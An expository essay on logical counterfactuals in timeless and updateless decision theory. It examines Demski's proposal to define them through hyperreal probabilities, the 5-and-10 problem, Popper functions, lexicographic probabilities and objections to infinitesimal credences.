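# Hyperreal probabilities and logical counterfactuals in timeless and updateless decision theory

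## What is a logical counterfactual, and why would anyone use infinitesimal probabilities to define one?

A logical counterfactual, which philosophers also call a counterpossible, is a claim about what would be the case if some logically false statement were true. Such a claim might begin "if seven were even" or "if this program, which returns 5, had returned 10". People make these claims with some confidence. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) mentions the case of P = NP, the statement that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If P equalled NP, the cryptography that protects the Internet would fail. This claim seems sensible now, and it would still seem sensible after someone proved that P and NP differ.

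Logic does not obviously explain why. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything (the principle of explosion), so once "P ≠ NP" is a theorem, "P = NP" implies both that the cryptography fails and that it holds forever. Robert Stalnaker's influential account of counterfactuals has the same problem. It evaluates a conditional at the nearest possible world where the "if" clause holds, and if there is no such world, it counts the conditional as true, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. Logicians are still working on the problem, and *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) is a recent contribution.

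Logical counterfactuals matter in decision theory because a deterministic program that weighs two actions will take only one of them, and the claim that it takes the other is false in the same way as "seven is even." In October 2018, Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley suggested evaluating such claims by giving the false statement an infinitesimal probability, which is positive but smaller than every positive real number, and then using ordinary conditional probability.

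### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists usually rank actions by expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent acts that way. For an action A and possible states of the world S:

EU(A) = sum over S of P(S if A) × U(S & A)

Here U measures how good an outcome is. The formula leaves open what "P(S if A)" means. Probability theory has a candidate ready, the conditional probability of S given A, which textbooks define as a ratio:

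P(S | A) = P(S & A) / P(A), provided that P(A) is not zero.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks actions by expected utility conditional on the agent taking them. Causal decision theory (CDT) instead ranks actions by what they would bring about, on the grounds that an action can be evidence for a state without causing it.

The two rules lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

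| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe a predictor that has been right 99% of the time. Conditional on taking one box, the agent expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Conditional on taking both, it expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box. CDT treats the contents of the opaque box as already fixed. For any probability q that the box is full, taking it alone is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so CDT recommends taking both. One-boxers point out that they end up rich, and two-boxers reply that the problem rewards irrationality. The debate has lasted more than half a century.

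Yudkowsky and Soares note in a footnote that EDT takes one box unless the agent already assigns probability 1 to taking both. In that case P(one box) is zero, so conditioning on taking one box requires dividing by zero, and the expected utility of that action is undefined.

In the debate around Demski's proposal, "bring about" has a wider sense than in most philosophy journals. Causal decision theory (CDT) in this debate may include logical dependence as well as physical causation, so under such a theory an agent's choice can bring about what a perfect copy of the agent does on another planet.

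### Agents that know their own source code

If a program A() uses no randomness, the action it returns is a matter of arithmetic, like the sum of 6288 and 1048, even if nobody has run the calculation. If A() returns *a*, then "A() returns *b*", where *b* is a different action, is mathematically false rather than an unlikely event or an unrealized possibility.

The usual form of CDT avoids logical counterfactuals. It uses a diagram of causes and effects, cuts the links between the physical action and its causes, and sets the action by hand. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates the problem with this approach using two identical deterministic agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent holds the other agent's chance of cooperating fixed at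 some p, calculates an expected payoff of 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, and defects. But this calculation includes cases where one copy defects and the other cooperates, so CDT still relies on an impossible case, since two runs of the same deterministic program on the same input must give the same output. The paper argues that the counterfactual should instead vary the algorithm's output everywhere the algorithm runs.

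Two theories from August 2009 build on this thought. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* described Timeless Decision Theory (TDT), in which an agent chooses as if it set the output of the abstract computation it runs, and therefore the behaviour of every other copy or simulation of that computation. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* first stated what became updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent considers what would follow if its source code returned one string rather than another for a given input, and picks the response that looks best from its prior, before updating on its observations.

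Both theories require working out what would follow if "my algorithm outputs *a*" were true, for each available *a*. The statement is logically false for every *a* except the one the algorithm actually outputs. Neither Dai's post nor Yudkowsky's gave a complete method for doing this. Dai's agent consults a "mathematical intuition subroutine" whose contents Dai did not specify, and Yudkowsky conceded that the theory did not yet include a way to draw the dependences between computations.

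In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why the agent should suppose a mathematical falsehood when it could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". That supposition is consistent, since somebody could have built a different agent. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this reading because their agent considers what would happen if this very decision process reached a different conclusion, not if it used some other process. Schwarz's version does remove the contradiction, but an agent that is certain of its own source code gives probability zero to being another kind of agent, so it still has to condition on something with probability zero.

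### The 5-and-10 problem

The standard test case is very small. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and money is all it cares about. It is deterministic and knows its own source code. Now suppose, as Jessica Taylor does in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, that its model of the world gives probability 1 to its taking the $5. To evaluate the other bill, EDT needs

P(gets $10 | takes $10) = P(gets $10 & takes $10) / P(takes $10) = 0/0.

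A working program has to use some arbitrary estimate for the expected payoff of taking the $10. If that estimate is low, say zero, the agent takes the $5, so its belief that it would take the $5 is correct. Because it never takes the $10, it never discovers that the estimate is wrong. The agent could instead always take the $10 and have an arbitrary estimate for the $5. This outcome is better, but requiring only that beliefs match behaviour doesn't favour it over the first.

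CDT handles the choice between $5 and $10 correctly because it always has a defined estimate for each action. But Taylor notes that an agent that always takes the $10 can only imagine taking the $5 in a world where some physical law has failed, and that failure could affect much more than which bill the agent takes.

The informal versions sound like jokes. On the LessWrong wiki page *5 and 10*, the agent reasons that because it maximises money, $5 would have to be the larger sum if it took the $5. The careful version in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) is more troubling. There, an agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the 5 I get *x*, and if I take the 10 I get *y*". If it finds one with *x* larger than *y*, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. One would expect it to find no such proof.

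Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0". Suppose P has a proof. An agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the 5. The first half of P is then true, and so is the second half, because its "if" clause is false and a false statement implies anything. So if P is provable, P is true, and the formal system in which the agent searches can prove this implication. Löb's theorem says that whenever such a system proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. A proof of P therefore exists, and the agent finds it and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although every step in it is valid. Giving the agent more time to think doesn't help, because the argument already assumes a long enough search.

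Explosion can also make an impossible action look too good. Soares and Fallenstein imagine using a proof-searching procedure to find the best action for a program that is hard-wired to return "Low", where High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. One can prove in arithmetic that the program does not return Med, and therefore also that "if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3". A procedure that happens to check Med before High will then recommend Med. Plain logical implication is therefore too weak a notion of "if" for choosing actions.

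Learning from experience doesn't solve the problem either. Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) describes the same problem for an agent that uses a logical inductor, a process that assigns probabilities to logical sentences much as a betting market would. Bets of the form "if the agent takes the 10, it will do badly" are called off whenever the agent takes the 5, so a rich trader can keep placing them and keep the estimated value of taking the 10 low without ever losing money.

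But the bad state disappears if the agent assigns any positive probability ε to taking the $10 and the rest of its model is correct. P(gets $10 | takes $10) is then ε/ε, which is 1, so the agent wants the $10. Taylor's post starts from this fact. The obvious remedy is exploration, which makes the agent take every action with a small positive probability. This works in the plain 5-and-10 problem, but the agent then sometimes takes the worse action, and Garrabrant points out that a rare bad action could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions.

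If an action has positive probability, an agent can condition on it without dividing by zero, but the resulting estimate can still be wrong. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that nearly always goes left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Conditional on going right, the agent is probably insane, and terrible things follow. So it goes left, for a reason that has nothing to do with what lies to the right.

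### Demski's proposal

The ratio ε/ε is 1 however small ε is, so shrinking ε makes the agent less likely to actually do something foolish without changing the conditional probability. In the post *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 1)* (4 October 2018), Demski makes ε infinitesimal. The hyperreal numbers extend the real numbers with infinitesimals, so a hyperreal probability distribution can give "A() returns 10" a probability that is above zero but smaller than every positive real number. Because that probability isn't zero, the ratio is defined, and rounding it to the nearest real number, its standard part, gives an ordinary conditional probability. In Demski's phrase, counterfactuals "should look like conditionals in hyperreal probability distributions".

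Demski was responding to Taylor, whose conditional-oracle version of EDT (COEDT) defines conditionals on actions the agent doesn't take as limits under ever smaller random deviations. Demski at first thought limits were too contrived to belong in a basic account of rationality. He changed his mind because of the hyperreals, since one can think of an infinitesimal probability as a sequence of ordinary positive probabilities that shrinks towards zero, and philosophers had already connected infinitesimals with the general problem of conditioning on events of probability zero.

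It is easy to run together two claims about this idea. One is that hyperreal probabilities can *represent* logical counterfactuals, which is to say that for any sensible set of answers to "what if A() returned 10?" some distribution yields those answers as conditionals. The other is that something *selects* the right distribution. The 5-and-10 problem is enough to pull them apart. Here are two distributions for an agent that is all but certain to take the $5:

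| What happens | Sane distribution | Spurious distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Takes $5, gets $5 | 1 − ε − ε² | 1 − ε − ε² |
| Takes $10, gets $10 | ε | ε² |
| Takes $10, gets nothing | ε² | ε |

If ε is infinitesimal, ε² is infinitely smaller than ε. In the sane column, the probability of getting $10, given that the agent takes the $10, is ε/(ε + ε²), whose standard part is 1. In the spurious column it is ε²/(ε + ε²), whose standard part is 0. The two columns are identical when rounded to real numbers, because both give probability 1 to taking the $5 and getting $5, so observing an agent that takes the $5 can't distinguish them. Checking for consistency with the agent's own behaviour doesn't help either, and if anything favours the spurious column, because an agent using the sane column takes the $10 and has to revise its belief about itself, while an agent using the spurious column takes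 the $5 and finds its belief confirmed. Infinitesimals therefore make the conditional probability defined, but its value can be as bad as the arbitrary answers it was meant to replace.

Demski acknowledged in the post that the idea does not solve decision problems alone, because it is "far from obvious" how to construct hyperreal distributions over logic that give reasonable counterfactuals. He called the whole post a set of conjectural sketches. In a later post, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he still concludes that counterfactual expectations should equal conditional probabilities, but reports that he still has no concrete construction that avoids the known difficulties.

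The right distribution is easy to pick out by eye for two banknotes, but not for the whole of logic, because supposing one false statement true means deciding which others to suppose true with it. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic a deterministic algorithm would break if it returned something other than its actual output, and what would happen to all the other algorithms. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's program, which in fact takes both boxes. "The program takes one box" then gets an infinitesimal probability, which somebody has to divide among the cases where the statement is true. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 if nearly all of that probability goes to cases where the predictor's copy also takes one box, but nothing if nearly all of it goes to cases where the agent alone departs from its program, because the opaque box is then empty.

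## What do hyperreal probabilities add when an event has probability zero?

Philosophers first met the problem of conditioning on probability zero with events that are logically possible. Suppose someone throws a dart at a board, and the chance of hitting any region is proportional to its area. For any n, the vertical line down the middle of the board fits inside a strip that covers 1/n of the board. The chance that the exact centre of the dart lands on the line is therefore below 1/n for every n, and zero is the only real probability that small. Yet the dart could land there, and if it did, it would surely be as likely to hit the top half of the line as the bottom half. *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran 2014) adds the cases of a fair coin that lands heads on every one of infinitely many flips and a physical constant that has one exact value.

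In 1980 Brian Skyrms and David Lewis proposed assigning such events infinitesimal probabilities, so that an agent assigns zero only to what it has completely ruled out. Mathematicians had long thought infinitesimals inconsistent, but in the 1960s Abraham Robinson gave them a sound basis in the hyperreal numbers.

In the 5-and-10 problem, an action has probability zero because the agent is certain about its own choice, and there are only a few outcomes. Several standard objections to infinitesimal probabilities depend on having infinitely many outcomes, so they are more of a problem for the dart example than for the 5-and-10 problem.

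### Building the hyperreals

The construction starts with infinite sequences of real numbers. An ordinary real number r becomes the constant sequence (r, r, r, …), and addition and multiplication work term by term. The sequence ε = (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …) will be an infinitesimal.

Sequences alone don't behave like numbers. If you multiply (1, 0, 1, 0, …) by (0, 1, 0, 1, …), you get zero everywhere although neither factor is zero, and neither of the two is larger than the other. To repair this, one has to fix which sets of positions count. A free ultrafilter is a collection of sets of positions, the "large" sets, that obeys five rules:

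- The set of all positions is large, and the empty set is not.
- The overlap of two large sets is large.
- Any set that contains a large set is large.
- For every set of positions, either the set or its complement is large.
- No finite set is large.

Two sequences now count as the same hyperreal number if they agree on a large set of positions. One number is smaller than another if its terms are smaller on a large set. Depending on the ultrafilter, either the odd positions or the even positions form a large set, so (1, 0, 1, 0, …) equals 1 under some ultrafilters and 0 under others.

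A number is infinitesimal if its absolute value is below 1/k for every positive whole number k. ε is infinitesimal because all its terms after the kth are below 1/k, and the finitely many exceptions never form a large set. It is greater than zero because every term is. Its reciprocal (1, 2, 3, …) is infinite. Every finite hyperreal is infinitely close to exactly one real number, called its standard part and written st. For example, st(3 + 5ε) = 3.

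Ordinary algebra still works with hyperreals because of the transfer principle. A first-order statement, one that generalises over numbers but not over arbitrary sets of numbers, is true of the reals exactly when its counterpart is true of the hyperreals. Every nonzero real has a reciprocal, for example, so every nonzero hyperreal does too. The principle doesn't cover statements that generalise over arbitrary sets. Wenmackers's example in *Infinitesimal Probabilities* is the rule that every nonempty set of reals with an upper bound has a least upper bound. In the hyperreals, this rule fails for the set of infinitesimals. If its least upper bound u were infinitesimal, 2u would be a larger infinitesimal, and if u were not infinitesimal, u/2 would be a smaller upper bound.

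*Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* (Halpern 2018, first version 2001) uses a much smaller number system with infinitesimals. This is the field ℝ(ε), formed by adding a single infinitesimal ε to the reals and closing under arithmetic, so it contains expressions such as (3 + ε)/(1 − ε²). The coefficients at the lowest power of ε where two polynomials differ determine which polynomial is larger. ℝ(ε) lacks the full transfer principle, but constructing it doesn't require an ultrafilter.

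### Dividing before rounding

With hyperreal probabilities, the conditional probability of A given B is

P(A | B) = st( P(A & B) / P(B) ).

The division has to come first. If one rounds to real numbers first, the result is 0/0 again.

Suppose a coin lands on its edge with probability ε, and the probability that it lands on its edge and then rolls off the table is 3ε/4 − ε². Because ε stands for the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, these two hyperreals summarise a whole series of ordinary distributions:

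| Position in the sequence | P(edge) | P(edge and rolls off) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.1 | 0.065 | 0.65 |
| 100th | 0.01 | 0.0074 | 0.74 |
| 1000th | 0.001 | 0.000749 | 0.749 |
| Hyperreal | ε | 3ε/4 − ε² | 3/4 − ε |

The standard part of the last ratio is 3/4. (The joint probability at the first position would be −1/4, which is not a valid probability, but a single position never affects the result.) As with the banknotes, the answer depends only on how the probability of B divides between the cases with A and the cases without A.

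### Popper functions and lexicographic probabilities

Karl Popper avoided the division altogether by taking conditional probability as basic. A Popper function C takes two statements, and C(a, b) is the probability of a given b. Brickhill and Horsten (2016), in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, give these axioms:

1. C(a, a) = 1.
2. Unless C(not-a, a) = 1, the probabilities given a obey the usual laws, including addition for finitely many alternatives.
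3. C(a and b, d) = C(a, d) × C(b, a and d).
4. If C(a, b) and C(b, a) are both 1, then conditioning on a and conditioning on b always give the same result.

The unconditional probability of a statement is its probability given a tautology. For the dart, the probability of hitting the line is 0, and the probability of hitting the top half given that it hits the line is 1/2. The third axiom then becomes 0 = 0 × 1/2, which would also hold with any other number in place of 1/2.

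The exception in the second axiom covers contradictions. Given a contradiction, every statement has probability 1, including the contradiction's negation. This is the probabilistic form of the principle of explosion. A Popper function therefore helps the agent with the banknotes only if "the agent takes the $10" does not count as a contradiction, even though logic refutes the statement.

Lexicographic probabilities use several ordinary probability distributions, μ₀, μ₁, μ₂ and so on, in order of priority. The economists Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel developed the version that Halpern studies. The first distribution describes what the agent believes, and the later ones are fallback hypotheses. To condition on B, the agent deletes every distribution that gives B probability zero and conditions the rest as usual. In the sane version of the 5-and-10 problem, μ₀ gives probability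 1 to the agent taking the $5, μ₁ to it taking the $10 and getting $10, and μ₂ to it taking the $10 and getting nothing. Conditioning on taking the $10 deletes μ₀ and puts μ₁ first, so the agent expects $10. The spurious version swaps μ₁ and μ₂, so the agent expects $0.

Halpern's recipe for turning such a list into a hyperreal distribution is to weight each fallback by a higher power of ε:

(1 − ε − ε²)μ₀ + εμ₁ + ε²μ₂.

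Applied to the sane list for the banknotes, this gives back the sane hyperreal distribution.

### Translating between them

In his post, Demski relied on the idea that Popper's axioms are in some sense equivalent to hyperreal probabilities. Vann McGee proved the main result in 1994. As Easwaran reports it, rounding all the conditional probabilities of any hyperreal probability function to their standard parts gives a Popper function, and every Popper function can be produced this way. However, many different hyperreal functions round to the same Popper function.

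Halpern showed that some of the information lost in the rounding can affect choices. Suppose an agent gives p probability 1/2 + ε and not-p probability 1/2 − ε. It would rather win a prize if p is true than the same prize if p is false, but it switches if the prize for not-p is even a cent larger. No Popper function produces this pattern, but a lexicographic list does if μ₀ gives p and not-p probability 1/2 each and μ₁ gives p probability 1. Demski's proposal rounds, so it loses such tie-breakers, though that seems a small loss for an agent choosing between $5 and $10.

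Halpern counts two representations as equivalent if they rank all real-valued gambles in the same order. When the set of possible states is finite, every lexicographic list has an equivalent hyperreal distribution and vice versa. When the set is infinite, every list still has a hyperreal equivalent, but some hyperreal distributions have no equivalent list. Halpern's example is a random choice among all the natural numbers, each with probability ε. In an equivalent list, the first distribution to give any number a positive probability would have to give every number the same positive real probability. That probability would be more than 1/N for some whole number N, so any N of the numbers would have a total probability above 1.

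Popper functions and lexicographic lists also match exactly in finite spaces, provided that the fallback distributions don't overlap. Halpern credits Wolfgang Spohn with showing that they still match in infinite spaces if probabilities add up over countably many alternatives. Without that condition, they may not match.

Brickhill and Horsten define a kind of hyperreal-valued probability function on infinite spaces. They take finite samples of the possible outcomes, calculate an event's weighted share of each sample, and use an ultrafilter to combine the shares into one number. They prove that for every Popper function, some function of this kind gives every possible outcome a positive probability and is everywhere infinitesimally close to the Popper function. They also prove the converse. In a second theorem, they put the values of these functions in lexicographic order, even though the degrees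 of infinitesimality can descend without end. This does not contradict Halpern's negative result, which concerns well-ordered lists of ordinary distributions.

For an agent with finitely many options and outcomes, the three formalisms give the same rounded conditional probabilities, and choosing among them is largely a matter of convenience.

None of them allows every set of conditional probabilities. Halpern describes four states in which the first is as likely as the second, the third is as likely as the fourth, the third is twice as likely as the first, and the second is twice as likely as the fourth. Each comparison makes sense on its own as a probability conditional on a pair of states, but together they imply that the second state is both as likely as the first and four times as likely, a contradiction that infinitesimals can't remove.

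This kind of consistency does not help with the choice between the banknotes. No state includes both taking the $5 and taking the $10, so one can pick any distribution for what happens given the first action and any other given the second, and combine them with weights 1 − ε and ε. The laws of probability therefore do not limit how badly the untaken action may turn out.

### Counterfactuals about things that could have happened

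Philosophers already use these tools for ordinary counterfactuals, whose "if" clauses describe something unlikely but possible. In Hannes Leitgeb's 2012 probabilistic semantics, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true, roughly, when the chance of B given A is very high. So "if I had dropped the cup, it would have fallen" can be true even if physics leaves a tiny chance of the cup flying sideways. A can itself have chance zero, because the semantics uses Popper functions, which treat conditional chance as basic.

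In *Remote Possibilities in Branching Time Structures*, Wenmackers (2024) assigns infinitesimal probabilities to individual histories in a tree of possible histories that share a past and split wherever the future is open. For example, an endless series of coin flips produces infinitely many histories, and if all are equally likely, each has a real-valued probability of zero. Wenmackers distinguishes an "appreciable" possibility from a "remote" one, which is infinitely less probable. The paper builds on the philosopher Storrs McCall's branching account of counterfactuals about history. McCall had already suggested using infinitesimals in 1994.

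In both accounts, the physical set-up (the chances of the coin or the structure of the tree) largely determines what would have happened on the branch not taken. Demski's proposal leaves the corresponding question open, and a deterministic program has no comparable branch on which it returns something else.

### Objections to infinitesimal probabilities

Easwaran accepts that agents must be able to learn events of probability zero, but argues that their degrees of belief are never hyperreal, at least for propositions that don't themselves mention hyperreals. The argument assumes that an agent's beliefs depend on the physical facts, that real numbers describe those facts completely, and that the function from facts to beliefs isn't wildly complex. Standard set theory without the axiom of choice leaves open whether any function from real numbers to nonstandard hyperreals exists, because such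 a function would yield a set of reals with no well-defined length. Easwaran concludes that hyperreals have more structure than any physical agent's beliefs could. Alan Hájek had earlier made the related objection that infinitesimal probabilities are "ineffable" because nobody can pick out which infinitesimal an event has.

This is a good argument against taking the numbers literally, but Demski's proposal doesn't require that. Easwaran allows hyperreals as a calculating device, and exempts Popper functions and lexicographic lists from the argument because they can be defined constructively. A program could store three distributions in order of priority and act on the rounded conditionals without having any hyperreal beliefs. The field ℝ(ε) can also be defined constructively, since polynomials in ε don't require the axiom of choice.

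A commenter on Demski's post thought hyperreals were the wrong tool because infinitesimals break limits. For example, the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … no longer approaches zero, because it never gets within an infinitesimal distance of it. This is a serious drawback, since much of probability theory consists of limits and integrals. Halpern gives a similar example, the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, …, which has no least upper bound in ℝ(ε) because 1 − ε is greater than every term. Halpern gets around this by taking limits separately for each power of ε. The problem matters for an agent reasoning about infinitely many possible worlds, but not for one that averages over finitely many outcomes, which needs only finite sums.

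The commenter also suggested that Demski might need only plain sequences of real numbers, without an ultrafilter. That is clearly right for the coin on its edge, where the ratios 0.65, 0.74, 0.749 converge to 3/4. Every free ultrafilter gives the same answer, because all but finitely many terms lie within any given distance of 3/4. The ultrafilter makes a difference only if the ratios don't converge. If the coin always rolls off in the even-numbered distributions and never does in the odd-numbered ones, a plain sequence gives no conditional probability, while the hyperreals give 1 or 0, depending on whether the even positions form a large set.

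Nobody can check which ultrafilter is being used. The usual axioms imply that free ultrafilters exist, but Wenmackers notes that they also provably rule out an explicit example. In a fair lottery on the natural numbers, the choice of ultrafilter can make only a tiny difference. The probability of drawing an even number, for example, is either exactly 1/2 or less than 1/2 by an infinitesimal. For some stranger sets of numbers, though, the probability can be anything from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Wenmackers replies that ordinary real-valued probability is arbitrary in the same way once it covers every subset of an infinite space. That is fair, but it doesn't help an agent whose choice depends on the answer. It is probably sensible to treat a conditional probability that varies with the ultrafilter as undefined.

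Other objections apply only to infinite spaces. Hájek describes an arms race in which defenders of infinitesimals enrich the range of probabilities and critics respond with a larger set of outcomes, such as a spinner that can stop at any hyperreal number. Alexander Pruss proved in 2013 that no fixed range of values is rich enough for every set of outcomes. But defenders can choose the range to suit the problem, as Brickhill and Horsten's construction does. The arms race also doesn't arise for an agent that assigns probabilities to sentences, because a formal language has only countably many of them. Pruss has also argued that with infinitesimal probabilities, an event's probability can fail to be an average of its probabilities conditional on each alternative. If a fair lottery picks two natural numbers, then whatever the first number is, the second is almost certain to be larger, and whatever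 the second is, the first is almost certain to be larger. These failures need infinitely many alternatives, so they can't arise when an agent divides the possibilities among a few actions. In *Hyperreal worlds*, Pruss (2025) says that someone could accept all these critiques and still find room for hyperreal probabilities.

Timothy Williamson's 2007 objection does affect ratios. Two fair coins are flipped once a second forever, but the second coin starts one second late. All heads on the second coin seems exactly as likely as all heads on the first, because each is an infinite run of fair flips. It also seems as likely as all heads on the first coin from its second flip onwards, because those flips happen at the same moments. But the first coin's full run is half as likely as the run without its first flip, so the probability would have to equal half of itself, which is only possible if it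 is zero. Switching to Popper functions doesn't help, since the same three comparisons are inconsistent as conditional probabilities. *Infinitesimal Probabilities* (Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers, 2018) defends infinitesimals by denying that events with the same structure must have the same probability. That seems tolerable for coins but would be more awkward in decision theory, where we would like to treat two untaken actions the same if they differ only in their labels. With finitely many actions, at least, an agent can give them equal weights.

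Adam Elga raised the most damaging objection in 2004. He considered using infinitesimals to measure how well a probabilistic theory fits the actual history of the world, which usually has probability zero. But one can adjust the hyperreal probabilities to give that history any infinitesimal probability without changing any real-valued probability by more than an infinitesimal amount, so the measure indicates nothing about fit. In Demski's proposal, the overall scale of the infinitesimals cancels in a ratio, but their relative sizes are also arbitrary, and the sane and spurious distributions for the banknotes differ only in those relative sizes. The expected value of taking the $10 can therefore be anything from $0 to $10. Popper functions and lexicographic lists don't remove this freedom, because someone still has to choose the basic conditional probabilities or the order of the fallback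 hypotheses.

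## Can a refutable statement have a nonzero probability at all?

An agent can give an infinitesimal probability to a dart landing on a line because the dart could land there. A deterministic program can't return anything except its actual output, and the laws of probability may rule out even an infinitesimal probability for a false statement like "A() returns 10".

Let T be a theory such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and suppose that T refutes a statement φ, which means that it proves not-φ. Let P be any probability function that gives every theorem of T probability 1 and is finitely additive, so the probabilities of finitely many exclusive alternatives add up. Then:

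1. P(not-φ) = 1, because not-φ is a theorem.
2. P(φ) + P(not-φ) = 1, because exactly one of the two is true.
3. Therefore P(φ) = 1 − 1 = 0.

None of these steps requires the probabilities to be real numbers. In the hyperreals, 1 − 1 is also exactly 0, so conditioning on φ still means dividing zero by zero. Infinitesimals can distinguish a very small set of possibilities from an empty one, as with the dart, but the set of possibilities for φ is empty because no model of T (a mathematical structure that satisfies T's axioms) makes φ true.

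This problem arises for every deterministic program that halts. If A() runs for a million steps and returns 5, one can turn the record of the run into a proof in PA that it returns 5, so PA refutes "A() returns 10". In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski describes "fully respecting logic" as moving to probability 1 when something is proven and to 0 when it is refuted. An agent like that can still give φ a positive probability before it finds the refutation, but this requires an account of logical uncertainty. If the agent already believes everything T proves, infinitesimals alone can't give φ a positive probability.

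The argument can fail in only three ways, and people have tried all of them: the agent gives some theorem a probability below 1, T doesn't refute φ, or φ and not-φ are not exclusive and exhaustive alternatives.

### Doubting the axioms

A proof of not-φ uses only finitely many axioms, α₁ to αₙ. Together with φ, they form a contradiction in pure logic. So if an agent is certain of pure logic but not of the axioms, its probabilities must satisfy

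P(φ) ≤ P(not-α₁) + … + P(not-αₙ).

To give φ probability ε, the agent must therefore doubt at least one of these axioms to degree ε/n or more. This looks harmless, since an axiom with probability 1 − ε still rounds to 1. The damage appears when the agent conditions on φ. The axioms can't all hold if φ does, so

P(not-α₁ | φ) + … + P(not-αₙ | φ) ≥ 1.

After conditioning on φ, the agent can be almost certain that an axiom is false, even if it had only infinitesimal doubt about that axiom before. This can also happen with Popper functions. They can give every axiom an unconditional probability of 1, but the second inequality still applies to their probabilities given φ.

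Suppose a program adds 2 and 2, returns 5 if the sum is 4, and otherwise returns 10. The refutation of "the program returns 10" uses the program's definition and the rules of addition. Suppose also that the agent gives probability ε to the rules of addition failing here and ε² to the program departing from its definition. If the program returned 10, addition would almost certainly have failed. If the two probabilities were swapped, addition would almost certainly have worked, and only the program would have departed from its definition.

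If 2 + 2 were 5 and subtraction still worked, subtracting 2 from both sides twice would give 0 = 1. Multiplying by 10 would then give 0 = 10, so a $10 bill would be worth nothing. The prior therefore has to specify which axiom fails and how far the failure spreads.

*An approach to logical counterfactuals inspired by the Demski prior* uses a random process to define the probability of ψ given φ. The Demski prior assigns probabilities to sentences by drawing sentences at random and keeping each one that is consistent with those already kept. The modified version starts with φ, which must be consistent on its own, and then draws sentences with weights that halve with every extra bit of length. It keeps each sentence that is true of the ordinary numbers and consistent with everything kept so far. With probability 1, the kept sentences settle every question in the language in the long run. The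 probability of ψ given φ is the chance that the kept sentences imply ψ.

The resulting probabilities are coherent, and φ gets probability 1. Short truths tend to come up early and be kept. If all but one of the axioms in a refutation have already been kept, the procedure must reject the last one. Nobody could run the procedure, because it uses every truth of arithmetic, though the post suggests PA as a substitute.

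A false φ causes another problem here because it implies everything. For an agent that in fact returns 5, "if A() returns 10, the payoff is 10" and "if A() returns 10, the payoff is 0" are both true, and the procedure may keep either. Once it has kept the fact that 10 is not 0, it can't keep both, so it keeps whichever it draws first. If the second sentence is one bit shorter, it is twice as likely to come first. A short sentence stating the general payoff rule could be drawn before either and lead to the sensible answer. The post presents something like this as a hopeful guess, on the grounds that many simple truths should come up early when φ is complicated. Even so, it seems odd for the value of a banknote to depend on the length of a sentence.

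### Models in which arithmetic is "inconsistent"

We can keep every axiom if φ is false but not refutable. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Adding the false statement "PA is inconsistent" to PA therefore creates no contradiction, and some models of PA make this statement true. These nonstandard models contain all the ordinary numbers plus extra numbers larger than any of them. One of the extra numbers encodes a "proof" of 0 = 1, but nobody could write this proof down because its number of steps is also an extra number.

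An agent can spread its probability over models of PA. Every theorem then gets probability exactly 1, but "PA is inconsistent" can have probability ε or an ordinary positive probability. In *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, Taylor lists these "model-theoretic counterfactuals" among the existing solutions to the 5-and-10 problem and gives modal UDT as the example.

Modal UDT is a version of updateless decision theory in which the agent's action depends on what PA can prove. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, and through the actions for each outcome. It takes the first action for which PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome", or a default action if there is no such proof. This requires an oracle that can tell whether a proof of any length exists.

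Suppose such an agent faces the $5 and $10 bills and considers the $5 first. It begins with the best outcome, $10, and checks whether PA proves "if I take the $5, I get $10". Since taking the $5 always yields $5, a proof of this would also prove that the agent doesn't take the $5. But the agent would respond to such a proof by taking the $5, and PA would have proved something false. So there is no such proof. The agent then checks "if I take the $10, I get $10", which PA easily proves, and takes the $10.

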